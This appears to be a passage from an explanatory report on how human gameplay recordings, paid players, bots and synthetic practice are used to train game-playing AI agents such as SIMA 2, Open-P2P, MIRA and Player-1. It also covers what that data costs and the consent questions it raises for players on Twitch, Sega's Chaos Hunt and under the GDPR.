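After each judgement, TrueSkill raises the winner's estimated skill and lowers the loser's, with larger changes when the result was unexpected. Ratings also change more for agents with few results. The software used the current ratings to choose the next pair that was expected to reduce uncertainty the most.

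Milani and colleagues included two human experts, both of them authors of the BEDD paper, along with the best 13 entries, a baseline agent and an agent that acted at random. The ratings below are averages over the four tasks on a normalised scale:

| Player | How it worked | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | Expert player | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | Expert player | 2.17 |
| GoUp | Followed steps planned by its developers, with image recognition to spot each goal | 0.73 |
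| UniTeam | Found the most similar recorded situation and copied the expert's actions | 0.13 |
| Baseline | Behaviour cloning from the demonstrations | −0.32 |
| Random | Random actions | −1.35 |

On this scale, GoUp got about 60% of the way from random actions to the lower-rated human, and the cloned baseline got about 30%. GoUp's developers had written the sequence of steps for each task themselves, so its lead came partly from their knowledge of Minecraft. The demonstrations alone hadn't yet produced an agent that could do these tasks well.

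Asking judges specific questions revealed problems that a single verdict would have hidden. GoUp made waterfalls nearly as often as the human experts did, but it chose worse places and took worse pictures. Agents that achieved nothing could still do well on the question about harming the village, because an agent that wanders at random seldom damages much. Rewarding only harmlessness could therefore produce an agent that does nothing.

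Minecraft agents have improved since 2022. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* reports that an agent whose gameplay training included no Minecraft succeeded at tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories. But these were fighting, mining and crafting tasks that a program can check from the state of the game. The results don't show how well the agent would build a house that people think suits its village.

### Marking progress in the Playhouse

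A BASALT judge gave one overall verdict on a video that might last several minutes. Such a verdict doesn't show which part of the agent's behaviour to change. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind asked for more precise judgements. They used the Playhouse, a simulated house full of furniture and toys where a person gives an agent instructions or asks it questions.

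The researchers started with an agent that had learned by imitating people. They recorded people interacting with it, then asked annotators to mark moments in the recordings when the agent moved closer to its goal or further from it. If the instruction was to put a ball on the bed, an annotator might mark progress when the agent picked up the ball and an error when it carried the ball into the wrong room.

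Each mark provides pairs of moments to compare within one recording. The agent's situation should score higher just after a mark of progress than just before it, and lower just after a mark of error. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs with the same logistic formula that Christiano and colleagues used to compare separate clips. They called this inter-temporal Bradley–Terry modelling because it compares two times instead of two attempts.

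Reinforcement learning against this reward model improved the agent on all the researchers' measures, including the judgements of people who gave the new agent instructions live. Their judgements are stronger evidence than a rise in the reward model's own score, because it is much harder for an agent to get credit for a failed task from a person who can see that the ball they asked for is still on the floor.

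### How DeepMind collected play for SIMA 2

Google DeepMind extended these methods from one simulated house to commercial games. Its first SIMA agent, from 2024, learned more than 600 simple skills, such as turning left or climbing a ladder. SIMA 2, which DeepMind announced in November 2025, is a version of the language model Gemini trained further on gameplay. It receives images of the screen, produces keyboard and mouse actions, and can talk to the user.

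DeepMind licensed the games from their developers. For training, it used seven commercial games, including Valheim (a Viking survival game), Satisfactory (a factory-building game) and Goat Simulator 3, and three research environments, including the Playhouse. All participants gave informed consent before starting. They received guided tutorials on the controls and the recording software, and DeepMind reimbursed them for their time.

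Some participants played freely, usually from the normal start of the game. They later watched the recording and described what they had been doing, linking each description to particular frames. This produces varied and fairly natural play, but the descriptions may not match what the player intended. Suppose a player sets out to collect wood, meets a wolf and kills it. "Kill the wolf" describes the last 20 seconds well, though the player had no such plan until the wolf appeared. An agent trained on this description may learn the right actions for "kill the wolf", even though nobody gave the player that instruction.

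DeepMind therefore also recorded people in pairs. One person, the Setter, watched the screen and gave instructions, while the other, the Solver, controlled the character. Each instruction came before the actions that carried it out, so the recording shows how a person responds to a request. DeepMind had used the same two roles in its earlier Playhouse research.

A free player decides what is worth doing, even if the later description gets it slightly wrong. A Solver's actions show how to carry out a goal chosen by the Setter, who knows that the session exists to produce training data. This is the right material for building an agent that follows instructions, but it is much weaker evidence of what either person would do if left alone with the game.

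In a more controlled format called game-tasks, a player started from a saved position with an instruction such as "Craft a stone axe". The recording ended when time ran out or the player decided the task was complete. Other participants watched recordings and judged whether the player had succeeded, or compared two attempts at the same task.

None of this play came with the player's reasoning, so DeepMind had a larger Gemini model add thoughts and dialogue that fitted what was on the screen to a relatively small number of good recordings. SIMA 2 learned from these additions to explain its actions. For example, it can say that it is walking to a red house because the user asked for one "colored like a ripe tomato". The added thoughts are Gemini's guesses about what a person doing the same thing might have thought.

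DeepMind also added moments of inactivity to these recordings so that the agent would stand still once it had finished. OpenAI and NVIDIA, by contrast, had deleted idle frames because their agents stalled. An agent that takes instructions has to stop when the task is done, because a few extra seconds of activity can undo the result.

After this imitation stage, DeepMind trained SIMA 2 by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. Participants supplied many of the tasks by exploring from random points in a game and suggesting things to do nearby. DeepMind then removed tasks that people couldn't finish within the time limit.

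### How well SIMA 2 did

For tasks that no program could check, DeepMind asked people to watch a video of each attempt and collected five independent ratings. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. Extra raters help less when the task is unclear, because all the raters may make the same mistake.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that, averaged over the training games, SIMA 1 completed 31% of tasks, SIMA 2 65% and people 71%. The agents had not seen these tasks in training. SIMA 1's figure comes from DeepMind's new test suite, which is much harder than its 2024 suite.

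The people in this comparison scored 71%, even though they had already played the games while recording training data. Some tasks allowed only three seconds, and people did better without the time limits. *SIMA 2* also mentions players who weren't paying attention at the start, delays in the recording system and the difficulty of precise control. The SIMA 2 agent came closest to people at interacting with objects and moving them around, and did worst at combat.

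Comparing SIMA 2 with ordinary Gemini models gives a rough measure of how much the gameplay training added. Without that training, the small Gemini model on which DeepMind based SIMA 2 completed 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. A model can learn a lot about a game from text without learning to control a character in it. The improvement came from human play, text added by Gemini and reinforcement learning, but DeepMind doesn't say how much each contributed.

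DeepMind also tested SIMA 2 in Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game, neither of which was used in its training. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in each. For comparison, DeepMind recruited people who played other video games but had never tried these two, and gave them written notes on the controls. On their first attempts at some of the tasks, they succeeded about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA.

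DeepMind concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a person playing these games for the first time. That seems fair, but people soon improve. Players had usually learned the game's rules and layout within two or three tasks, so DeepMind counted only first attempts. When people failed, they tended to run out of time, while agents searched in the wrong places.

### Gemini as instructor and judge

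Having people set tasks and judge attempts in every new game would be slow, so DeepMind tried using Gemini for both. One Gemini model uses a view of the game to propose a task that SIMA 2 can probably do. Another scores a video of SIMA 2's attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. The task-setting model also has access to earlier scores, so it can set more tasks that practise weak skills.

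People's judgements still influenced the scoring, because DeepMind adjusted the written rubric in Gemini's prompt until Gemini's scores agreed with people's choices of the better of two attempts in a small set of recordings. In the 2017 experiments, a reward model had to learn everything about the task from such comparisons. Gemini can already interpret a video, so it needed far fewer comparisons, only to correct how it applied the rubric.

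DeepMind first tried this in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks, such as picking up sticks or putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially reached 50 points on fewer than a quarter of these tasks. After several rounds it did so on all of them, and its average score passed that of people who had played the game for at least several hours.

The same Gemini-based reward model both trained the agent and measured its progress, which weakens this result. If the model overrated some habit, such as walking purposefully towards an object without using it, the agent would have learned the habit and its score would have risen anyway. In a more convincing second experiment, SIMA 2 practised on tasks that Gemini generated, then researchers gave it instructions themselves and watched how far it progressed through the game. It built a shelter within an hour, which the original SIMA 2 hadn't managed.

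The agent also practised in photorealistic city scenes generated by Genie 3, DeepMind's world model, and then did better on most tasks in natural landscapes that it hadn't practised in. In its announcement of *SIMA 2*, DeepMind says this kind of learning happens "without additional human-generated data". That is accurate for the practice itself, but SIMA 2 had learned to move and use menus from human play, and the scoring rubric depended on human preferences.

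Other developers also use human play mainly to get an agent started. *Player-1* (2026) describes an agent that learns from synthetic experience after training on only 16.4 hours of annotated human play, divided into 295,097 steps of a fifth of a second. Hiring players may be least practical for very long tasks, which SIMA 2 still struggles with. Google DeepMind (2026) has since begun research with EVE Online, a space game in which it wants agents to plan over weeks, months or even years, and nobody could demonstrate a plan of that length in a paid session of a few hours.

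### Other recordings by hired players and staff

Several developers have hired people to produce larger amounts of ordinary gameplay, with less focus on particular tasks. The best documented example is Open-P2P, a public dataset and set of models from the American company Player2. It followed an earlier agent, described in *Pixels to Play*, for which Yue and colleagues paid annotators to play specific games.

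| Dataset | Who played | Hours | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEDD | 20 contractors and three organisers | 361 | Four set tasks in Minecraft |
| Open-P2P | Experienced players | over 8,300 | Active play in more than 40 games and test environments |
| AceAction-5M, staff recordings | Full-time staff with a Gold rank | about 2,150 | Two shooting games |

Open-P2P's developers asked players to record only active play, not lobbies or waiting. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* describes automatic checks that flagged a video if one key was down for more than 60% of it, if the player pressed more than six keys at once, or if there was too little activity. A small policy also flagged recordings whose actions it gave a low probability. Human inspectors reviewed the flagged videos and a sample of the rest, and checked a player's recordings more often if the player had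 few accepted hours in the game.

The developers collected a small amount of data with a method similar to DAgger, in which an expert corrects the learner. A person watched the agent play, took over when it got stuck, and handed back control once it was in a sensible position. Only the person's actions went into training. These corrections make up less than 1% of the dataset, but they show how to escape situations that experienced players rarely get into.

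The resulting agent plays in real time on a powerful home computer. Its developers describe it as competitive with human players in several 3D games, though in their main evaluation people compared models of different sizes, not models with human players. Judges counted faults such as hitting walls, missing targets and standing idle, and generally preferred the larger models. Open-P2P also shows that an instruction can matter when the actions alone are ambiguous. In one maze from the shooting game Quake, a player must press three red buttons to open a door. The agent often missed one, but succeeded much more often when told to "press the red button".

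Like SIMA 2's free players, Open-P2P's players usually had no written goal, so Open-P2P used a commercial model to infer one from the videos afterwards. To get closer to players' real reasons, ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) had annotators say what they were thinking as they played. Speech recorded at the time is better evidence of intention than a goal inferred by a model, though talking may slow players down or make them play more deliberately than usual. ByteDance hasn't released the recordings, so this is hard for others to check.

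For Tencent's AceAction-5M, published in November 2026, Zhang and colleagues recorded staff playing two shooting games, Peacekeeper Elite for about 1,891 hours and Valorant for 261. The dataset covers 42 games, but nearly all the other games come from 811 hours of Open-P2P recordings that Tencent reused.

The staff's Gold rank is the fourth of nine in Valorant, so their play should be competent but not exceptional, and closer to ordinary play than professional matches are. But setting a single rank removes most of the variation in skill. The recordings contain few beginners' mistakes, and an agent would learn little from them about how beginners or experts behave.

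Tencent's labels mark where one goal ends and the next begins. Models wrote the labels and two other models checked them. Eight people then inspected 500 recordings, and 95.8% of their assessments found that the label fit what the player did. As with the wolf in Valheim, a label can fit the player's actions without matching the player's reason for them.

### What payment and instructions change

Hiring players lets researchers record behaviour that much of the data described so far underrepresents. Medal's clips overrepresent moments worth sharing, and professional matches show how people play for prize money. A hired player can spend an hour fencing in sheep because a researcher needs recordings of it, but the recordings then reflect what the researcher wanted as well as how the player usually plays.

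The players who built village houses for BEDD left the villagers alone, as their instructions required. An agent trained to imitate them may usefully learn the same restraint, but the videos don't show that Minecraft players generally treat villagers well. Unpaid players are free to rob the village, and some do. The slow turn that shows off the house at the end of each video also comes from the instructions, and an agent that imitates the videos closely will make that turn even when no one is watching.

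Instructions can also keep behaviour out of a dataset. Open-P2P's players left out the time they spent waiting, so an agent would learn little from the dataset about what to do in a lobby. The quality checks give players who want their hours accepted a reason to keep moving and avoid odd experiments. Flagging improbable actions could discourage unusual play even if the inspectors would have approved it. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is.

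Players paid by the hour have little reason to hurry. One contractor stared at a waterfall for three minutes and another kept exploring caves, and neither lost pay for it. Such cases were rare, and the players may have misunderstood when to stop. A fixed payment per task would instead tempt players to finish quickly with a house that was barely acceptable.

Judges respond to instructions too. BASALT's judges knew they were ranking competition entries, and the form drew their attention to things such as unnecessary blocks and the style of the village. Their rankings therefore show how well each agent met the organisers' idea of a good house. Players who had to live in the village might have given more weight to whether the house had a door.

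None of these projects reports recording paid and unpaid players on the same task, which would be the obvious way to measure how they differ. A developer could pay some people to build a village house, invite others to build one for fun on a public server, and compare how long they took, how often they damaged the village and how much their houses varied. It could then train one agent on each set of recordings and have judges compare the agents without knowing which was which.

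## What gameplay data costs and what can replace it

OpenAI paid players $20 an hour, before taxes and the hiring site's fees, to record Minecraft gameplay for *Video PreTraining*. At that rate, the 70,000 hours of gameplay that OpenAI took from web video would have cost $1.4 million. OpenAI spent about a ninth of that on players over the whole project and could probably have spent much less, because a small amount of paid gameplay was enough to label the web video.

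### What OpenAI paid for Minecraft play

Baker and colleagues advertised on Upwork, a freelancing site, and picked the first ten players at random from those who applied within a day. They report these costs:

| What OpenAI paid for | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Play used to train the inverse dynamics model | 1,962 | about $40,000 |
| Recordings of people building houses | about 420 | about $8,000 |
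| All play behind the published results, including the two rows above | about 4,500 | about $90,000 |
| All play, including recordings OpenAI didn't use | about 8,000 | about $160,000 |

The estimate of 8,000 hours is based on a constant rate of $20 an hour. Bugs in the recorder spoiled some of the play, and the researchers recorded other sessions for ideas they later dropped. Each hour they used therefore cost about $36 in wages.

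The inverse dynamics model worked out the actions in the web video, so its cost can be spread over all the hours it labelled:

$40,000 / 70,000 hours ≈ $0.57 per hour

Baker and colleagues concluded that $2,000 worth of recordings would probably have been enough for most of their results, because training the model on more than 100 hours of play had brought little benefit. That would bring the cost down to about three cents per hour of video. OpenAI spent only $320 on people to label still images for the filter that found clean footage, and half of that went to Amazon in fees.

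These figures leave out the cost of computing. Training the policy took about 155,000 processor-hours, which even at a dollar an hour would have cost about as much as all the players' wages.

Hour for hour, the house-building recordings also improved the agent's crafting far more than web video did. OpenAI needed the cheap web video for breadth and the expensive recordings to direct the agent towards a task.

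The method saves money only when a game has plenty of public video. If a game has just ten hours, recording 100 hours of play to label that video would cost $2,000, or $200 per hour of video labelled. A developer could instead pay someone $200 to play for another ten hours. Recording 100 hours for each of 1,000 games would cost $2 million in wages, which NVIDIA avoided by reading controller overlays.

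### What an hour costs in 2026

Pay for ordinary play has changed little since OpenAI's project. On the recruitment site OpenTrain AI, *AAA Gameplay Data Capture Specialist* offered $10–18 an hour for recording big-budget games, and *PC Gameplay Data Collection and QA Specialist* offered $18 for recording PC games with keyboard and mouse input for every frame. Claru's *Game Data Collector* (2026) offered similar work to people anywhere in the world, apparently for $15–25.

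More demanding play costs more. The rate for Claru's *Interactive Environment Data Collector* job (2026) was apparently $40–50 an hour. Players follow scripted scenarios and annotate their main decisions, and in some sessions they deliberately use poor strategies so that an agent can learn from a wider range of behaviour. The job was open only to people in the United States, which probably explains part of the difference in pay.

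| Route | Labour cost per hour of play | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hired players, ordinary play | $10–25 | Each extra hour costs as much as the last |
| Hired players, scripted play | $40–50 | The play reflects the script |
| Web video with inferred labels | $0.03–0.57 | The game needs a lot of public video |
| Clips that players save for themselves | close to zero | Few companies have access to them |

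A developer who buys finished recordings will pay more than these wages, since the seller also has to check the data and make a profit.

PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product* describes a Nigerian medical student who earns $15 an hour by strapping a phone to his forehead and filming himself making his bed. The buyer, Micro1, sells such footage to robotics companies. An hour of gameplay costs about the same and includes action labels, which the footage lacks.

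### Why some hours are nearly free and others expensive

Medal's users would play whether or not anyone trained an agent on their clips. Once they have uploaded a clip, another copy costs only storage and bandwidth, and multiple developers can train on the same clip. If every developer could get the same footage, nobody could charge much for it.

Sellers can charge for exclusive access, because competitors can't download a collection that only one company holds. They can also charge for action labels, which are easy to save during play but hard to recover afterwards. Medal has the clips and at least some of the action labels. At OpenAI's rate of $20 an hour, recording the 25 million hours that Medal's users may now upload in a year would cost $500 million, which happens to be the amount OpenAI reportedly offered for the entire company.

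Hired play is expensive because the player gives up time for it, though the developer gets to choose the task.

### Who gets the money

The creators whose videos OpenAI and NVIDIA used appear to have received nothing from either company. The investors and founders of Medal and General Intuition get most of the gains from Medal's clips, while the players get a free recording app.

Several new companies want to act as intermediaries. Worldmodeldata, a startup in Cambridge, England, announced £7 million in funding in July 2026. It licenses material from games built with the Unreal and Unity engines and combines the video with players' inputs and the positions of objects in the 3D scene. According to UKTN's *Worldmodeldata raises £7m to accelerate gaming data for AI training* (2026), the company's licences let developers and the gaming community earn money from gameplay. The published accounts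 don't include a rate or a split of the income between developers and players.

Worldmodeldata wants to collect a million hours of gameplay. UKTN gives the deadline as the end of 2026, while Tech.eu's *Worldmodeldata lands £7M to turn gaming data into AI training* (2026) puts it a year later. Even if the company spent all £7M on data, it would have only £7 per hour, and it also has to pay staff and build its product. It will therefore need to buy existing gameplay data or pay people later out of its sales. It had no signed customer contracts when it announced the funding, according to Dina (2026) in *Worldmodeldata raises £7M to train AI on video games*.

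Origin Lab has a similar plan and raised $8 million to turn licensed game worlds into training data, GamesBeat reported. Its co-chief executive, Anne-Margot Rodde, argues that the market will last only if both game studios and AI labs benefit, through "consent, attribution, revenue share, and usage tracking" (Pulse 2.0's *Origin Lab*). A studio is in a strong position because it owns the game, and a player who wants to sell a recording can't supply the game's internal data without the studio's help.

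Some players do get paid. The hourly jobs above and Nerve, the platform that General Intuition set up, pay them for assigned sessions. Pleiada, which licenses gameplay to AI labs and data brokers, promises "recurring revenue" for games that people would have played anyway. It recruits individual players, gaming guilds and esports teams, and says that every contributor has consented. Its recordings include each player's button settings, so a buyer can tell what a key press meant even if the player had reassigned the key. Pleiada doesn't publish what it pays or how many people have earned anything.

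Such payments are unlikely to match an hourly wage, because someone who was going to play anyway may accept fifty cents an hour to leave a recorder running, and millions of others could offer the same. Pleiada's players are more likely to earn a worthwhile amount if they sell something unusual, such as a whole team's synchronised recordings of one match.

### Sony's patent application

A Sony patent application published in July 2026 describes a game system that would train an agent on a user's own play and then let it take over chores such as collecting money or fighting a boss (Parker, 2026, *New Sony Patent Discusses The Possibility Of AI That Grinds Games*). A user could also pay for an agent trained on someone else's data, such as a famous player's, which would make players a different kind of buyer.

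News coverage presented this as a way for players to sell their data. The passage that Parker quotes says that the game system may receive a payment from the user who wants the data, but it doesn't say that the famous player gets a share. Sony could pass on all, some or none of the money.

Applying for a patent doesn't commit a company to making the invention. Sony filed this application in 2022, and Parker notes that games companies often patent ideas they never use. The application is evidence that Sony's engineers thought about a market in play data, but PlayStation owners can't currently sell their data through such a market. If one did open, prices would probably depend on how famous the player was, and most players' data would be worth very little to other players.

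### MIRA and Rocket League played by bots

A developer can avoid paying players by having programs play instead. In *MIRA*, Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) trained a world model of Rocket League entirely on matches between bots. The researchers came from General Intuition, the French laboratory Kyutai, and Epic Games, which owns Rocket League.

The bot, called Nexto, learned the game by playing against itself. It reads the exact position and speed of every car from the game's memory and chooses its controls 15 times a second. Hu and colleagues ran four copies in each two-against-two match and recorded the picture, key presses and physics for each car. They discarded any match in which one of the four computers had a problem, which left 82,983 matches, or 10,000 hours of play. The four views of each match add up to 40,000 hours of video.

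Microsoft's Muse predicts what one player will see from that player's controls, and models other players only as part of that view. MIRA receives the actions of all four players and generates all four views together, so it must learn which player caused each change. MIRA has 5 billion parameters and produces 20 frames a second on one processor. During training, the researchers added a different amount of noise to each frame so that the model learned to continue from imperfect frames like those it would later generate. Image quality held steady for five minutes, the longest period they measured.

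MIRA also worked fairly well with human players, who behave differently from the bots. Hu and colleagues compared the bots with roughly 5,000 hours of clips from Medal and found that Nexto performs about 390 actions a minute with little variation, while people range from almost none to about 350. MIRA can also keep a scene steady when all four cars are standing still, although no recording showed this.

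Its mistakes come largely from things the bots seldom or never did:

- The bots rarely leave the ball alone, so in MIRA an untouched ball tends to speed up and roll towards a goal.
- They start almost every match by boosting towards the ball, and MIRA sometimes makes a person's car do the same when the person hasn't pressed the key. In 40 minutes of human play, the researchers counted about 80 boosts and 30 jumps that nobody had asked for.
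- MIRA follows common controls almost perfectly but is worse at rare ones, such as rolling the car in the air.

In a test on a smaller, single-player version, the pictures stopped improving after about 50 hours of different matches, but the model kept getting better at following the controls as the researchers added more gameplay data.

MIRA was trained on games played by bots rather than people, so there were no players to pay or ask for consent. Human raters still judged how well the generated cars followed the controls, which let the researchers check that their automatic measure agreed with human opinion. The researchers also still needed a deal with the studio, which kept its rights over the game the bots played. The published dataset, General Intuition and Kyutai's *Rocket Science*, uses Rocket League footage with Epic's permission, and anyone who wants to use that footage commercially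 must ask Epic separately.

### Player-1's practice games

*Player-1* uses synthetic experience to train an agent, while MIRA uses it to train a world model. Researchers at Tencent and two universities in Singapore started with Qwen3.5, a model that could already process images and text, and trained it on 16.4 hours of human play from 172 games. At $20 an hour, that much play would cost $328.

The real cost was higher, but others had already paid most of it. The researchers selected the 16.4 hours from 2,544 recording sessions, including some by OpenAI's Minecraft players and some from Open-P2P, and added recordings of their own. A Gemini model wrote a goal for each recording and a reason for each action. Recordings that OpenAI had paid players $20 an hour to make were still in use in 2026, at no further cost in wages.

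The agent next practised in sixteen simple games that the researchers had built. Two are about aiming, five about combat, four about driving, four about navigation, and one about dragging items around a menu. A program gives the agent a point for, say, hitting a target or reaching a checkpoint. The colours, camera, layout and control sensitivity change between attempts, so the agent can't succeed by memorising one version.

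The researchers tested the smaller of their two agents on 100 Minecraft tasks, with three attempts at each:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Human play only | 17.67% |
| Practice games only | 16.67% |
| Human play, then practice games | 51.67% |

Neither kind of data was much use alone. Without human examples, the agent struggled to combine controls, such as aiming while moving. With only human examples, it never learned from the results of its own actions. Practising in a variety of games also mattered. The same amount of practice in only two of the games gave 39.33%.

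On a larger set of 300 Minecraft tasks, practice raised the same agent's success rate from 10.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from combat tasks, where success rose from 12.5% to 52.3%. On tasks that involved gathering materials, it rose only from 6.6% to 10.4%. Hitting a moving target is much the same skill in any game, but gathering a particular material in Minecraft requires knowing where to look and which tool to use, which the agent could not learn from the practice games. Minecraft was not one of those games, though the agent had already seen some of it in the human recordings. On 170 tasks from browser games, success rose by less than three percentage points.

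### Which human play keeps its value

Synthetic play probably makes an extra hour of ordinary human movement, aiming or driving less valuable. Bots can produce such play day and night, and a program can check whether the agent hit the target. A developer who once needed thousands of hours of shooting may now need a few dozen and a good set of practice games. SIMA 2, which practised on tasks that Gemini set and scored, is another step towards needing less human play.

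Synthetic practice replaced most of the hours of human play that a developer might otherwise have bought, but it may make the first few hours more valuable. In the Player-1 experiment, adding 16.4 hours of human play to the practice games raised success by 35 percentage points. On the larger test, the same human play raised the untrained model's success by only about one point when the agent had no practice afterwards. The two tests used different numbers of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large.

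Some of the rare behaviour that MIRA lacked is easy to produce without people. If the model needs examples of a ball at rest, the researchers can tell the bots to stop driving, because they know what is missing. The odd things that people do are much harder to script, since a developer who could list them all would have little need for the recordings. A beginner who misunderstands the rules, or a player who gives up a winning position to help a stranger, has to appear in real play before a developer would know to script the behaviour.

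Social behaviour is even harder to replace. Nexto outputs only driving controls, so its matches contain no conversation, and four copies of one program can't show how people with different habits learn to work together. The practice games also lack social behaviour, because their points come from things a program can check, and no program can reliably check whether a joke cheered up a losing team. A program that imitates human players could generate more social play, but it would be repeating what it had learned from people.

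Prices offer only weak support for this so far. Claru apparently paid more for deliberately poor strategies than for normal play, but the higher-paid work was in a more expensive country and included annotation. Companies still hire people for their judgement. ResumeGeni's *Video Game Specialist (US)* (2026) sought experienced PC players to rate AI-generated worlds. None of these listings sets a separate price for play in which people talk, bargain or quarrel.

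Such play would be expensive to commission. Four people at $18 an hour each cost $72 an hour, and they may not behave as they would among friends if they know they are being paid to socialise. Friends who already play together would cost less and behave more naturally, but each would have to agree to be recorded.

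## What players agree to

Recording friends as they play and talk would require each person's consent. Few of the developers described so far asked players for consent so directly.

### Five arrangements compared

The arrangements below are ordered from weakest to strongest consent, judged by how much players knew about the use of their data and how much they would have lost by refusing.

| Arrangement | How a player could refuse | Cases |
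|---|---|---|
| No request | Never post videos or compete in public | Web video for VPT and NitroGen; professional Counter-Strike and StarCraft II matches |
| A clause in the terms | Give up the game or site | Bleeding Edge; StarCraft II ladder replays; Lichess |
| Use by default, with an opt-out | Find the setting and turn it off | Medal; Twitch |
| A specific request at the time | Say no and play elsewhere | MineRL; AlphaStar's human opponents |
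| Informed consent with payment | Turn down the work | SIMA 2; OpenAI's hired Minecraft players |

The ranking is rough, because some clauses are much clearer than others. Many games built with the Unity engine automatically send data on play, called telemetry, to both the game's maker and Unity. Players see a short agreement at installation that explains the collection and names research as one use. *The Relationship Between Lockdowns and Video Game Playtime* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) used 251.88 billion hours of this playtime to test whether covid lockdowns made people play more. The study used only records of time played, and a player who had read the agreement could have expected that use. Bleeding Edge's players had much less chance of foreseeing Muse.

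Payment doesn't guarantee a free choice either, since someone short of money may accept terms they dislike. SIMA 2's participants were in the strongest position to refuse, because they wouldn't lose a game they already owned.

### Twitch's August 2026 decision

On August 12, 2026, Twitch announced a setting called Training for Generative AI, which was already on for every channel. While it is on, Twitch's owner, Amazon, may train generative models on the channel's streams, saved videos, clips and chat, and the text and images on the channel's page. LiveReacting's *Twitch AI Training Setting Is On by Default* (2026) quotes Twitch's example, in which streamers' audio helps improve captions across Amazon.

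Mike Minton, Twitch's chief product officer, explained during a live broadcast why the setting that allows AI training on streams is on by default: "If it was opt in, nobody would opt in." According to Engadget's *How to stop Twitch from training AI on your streams*, he added that almost every service has such settings on by default, and that Twitch was unusual in letting people opt out. It is hard to treat a streamer's silence as agreement when Twitch expected streamers to refuse if asked.

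Amazon may have started training on Twitch content long before the opt-out setting appeared. According to Malwarebytes' *Twitch wants your content for Amazon AI training* (2026), Minton said in April 2024 that Amazon was using Twitch content to prototype models, though not yet at "production scale". When asked in August 2026 whether Amazon had already used streamers' videos, he said he didn't know. The opt-out applies only to future training, and Twitch publishes no procedure for withdrawing content from earlier models.

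The opt-out also covers only models "whose purpose is to generate or synthesize text, audio, images, or video". That describes a world model that generates gameplay video, but it may not describe a policy that outputs button presses, so streamers can't be sure that opting out prevents their streams from being used to train a game-playing agent.

Twitch changed its privacy notice and its terms of service on the same day. The privacy notice now mentions using data to develop generative AI models. In the terms of service, the licence that streamers grant had allowed Twitch to use their content "in connection with monetizing the Twitch Services". The licence now refers to the business of "Twitch and/or its affiliates", which include Amazon (Stanciuc, 2026, *Twitch rewrote its licence terms the day it revealed AI training*).

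Warren Pandiscia, who has streamed for about ten years and has a little over 900 followers, sued Twitch and Amazon on August 20 on behalf of all affected creators. He argues that Twitch wouldn't have needed the new wording in its terms if the old licence had already allowed AI training. LiveReacting, which sells streaming software, points out that the terms still don't mention AI and that most of the update was about other things. Companies sometimes rewrite a clause to remove doubt, so the change alone doesn't prove that the old licence was too narrow. Pandiscia has a stronger argument in Twitch's promise not to make its policies materially less protective of information it has already collected unless the people affected consent, as described in PPC Land's *Twitch and Amazon sued over 2 years of undisclosed AI training* (2026). Neither company had responded when PPC Land reported on the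 case.

The Dutch privacy regulator advised Twitch users on August 20 to turn the setting off. It called the plan "very risky", according to MLex's *Twitch users shouldn't share data for Amazon AI training, Dutch watchdog warns* (2026). The advice was not a finding that Twitch had broken the law. Twitch kept the default, and its help page had the same wording when LiveReacting checked it again on September 7.

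### Sega's Chaos Hunt

Players of Chaos Hunt, a Sonic the Hedgehog alternate reality game, had raised a similar objection in June. In an alternate reality game, players follow clues across websites and other media. Bardhan (2026), in *Sonic fans couldn't wait for Sega's new alternate-reality game*, reported that fans were enthusiastic until they noticed the "AI training agreement".

To join, players had to tick a box accepting Sega's terms. According to Hitmarker's *Sega's new Sonic "Chaos Hunt" ARG seemingly contains hidden terms* (2026), the terms let Sega share players' registration details and behavioural patterns with unnamed AI companies for machine learning. Sega also promised "reasonable efforts" to stop those companies using personal information to develop their own models. Sega may have wanted outside companies to analyse the data on its behalf without keeping it for themselves,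 but players could hardly tell this from the terms.

Courts do sometimes enforce promises to make "reasonable efforts", although critics told players that the phrase has no binding force. A player would still struggle to prove that Sega hadn't tried. Players did at least have to tick a box, whereas under an ordinary Sega licence agreement for games sold on Epic's store, installing the game counts as acceptance. That agreement also lets Sega change the terms at any time.

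### Consent and legitimate interests under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires a company to have one of six lawful bases for using personal data. Three of them could apply to recorded play: the player consents, the company needs the data to carry out a contract with the player, or the company has a "legitimate interest" that the player's rights don't override. A contract to provide an online match justifies processing a player's button presses during the match, but it doesn't obviously justify training a model on them two years later.

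Article 4 defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement, and the regulation's preamble rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. A setting that is on by default therefore doesn't count as consent.

Whether consent is free depends partly on what happens to people who refuse. Under Article 7, regulators and courts must take "utmost account" of whether a company made its service conditional on consent to data use that the service doesn't need. Under the preamble, consent is presumed not to be free if people can't agree to separate uses separately. The clause in Bleeding Edge's licence agreement would probably fail on both counts if it were the only basis for training Muse. MineRL's consent page would do much better, since recording was its server's whole purpose. People must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, though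 withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful.

Most AI developers therefore rely on legitimate interests, as the French regulator CNIL notes in *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026). To do so, a developer has to identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and weigh the interest against people's rights and reasonable expectations.

Building a commercial agent can be a lawful interest. It is harder to show that large amounts of human play are necessary, because Microsoft's researchers trained a model of one Bleeding Edge map on 28 hours of play, and MIRA learned from bots. A company that wants an agent to handle thousands of games has a better argument for needing millions of people's clips, but not their faces. Players' reasonable expectations count against using Medal's older clips, which were uploaded before General Intuition existed.

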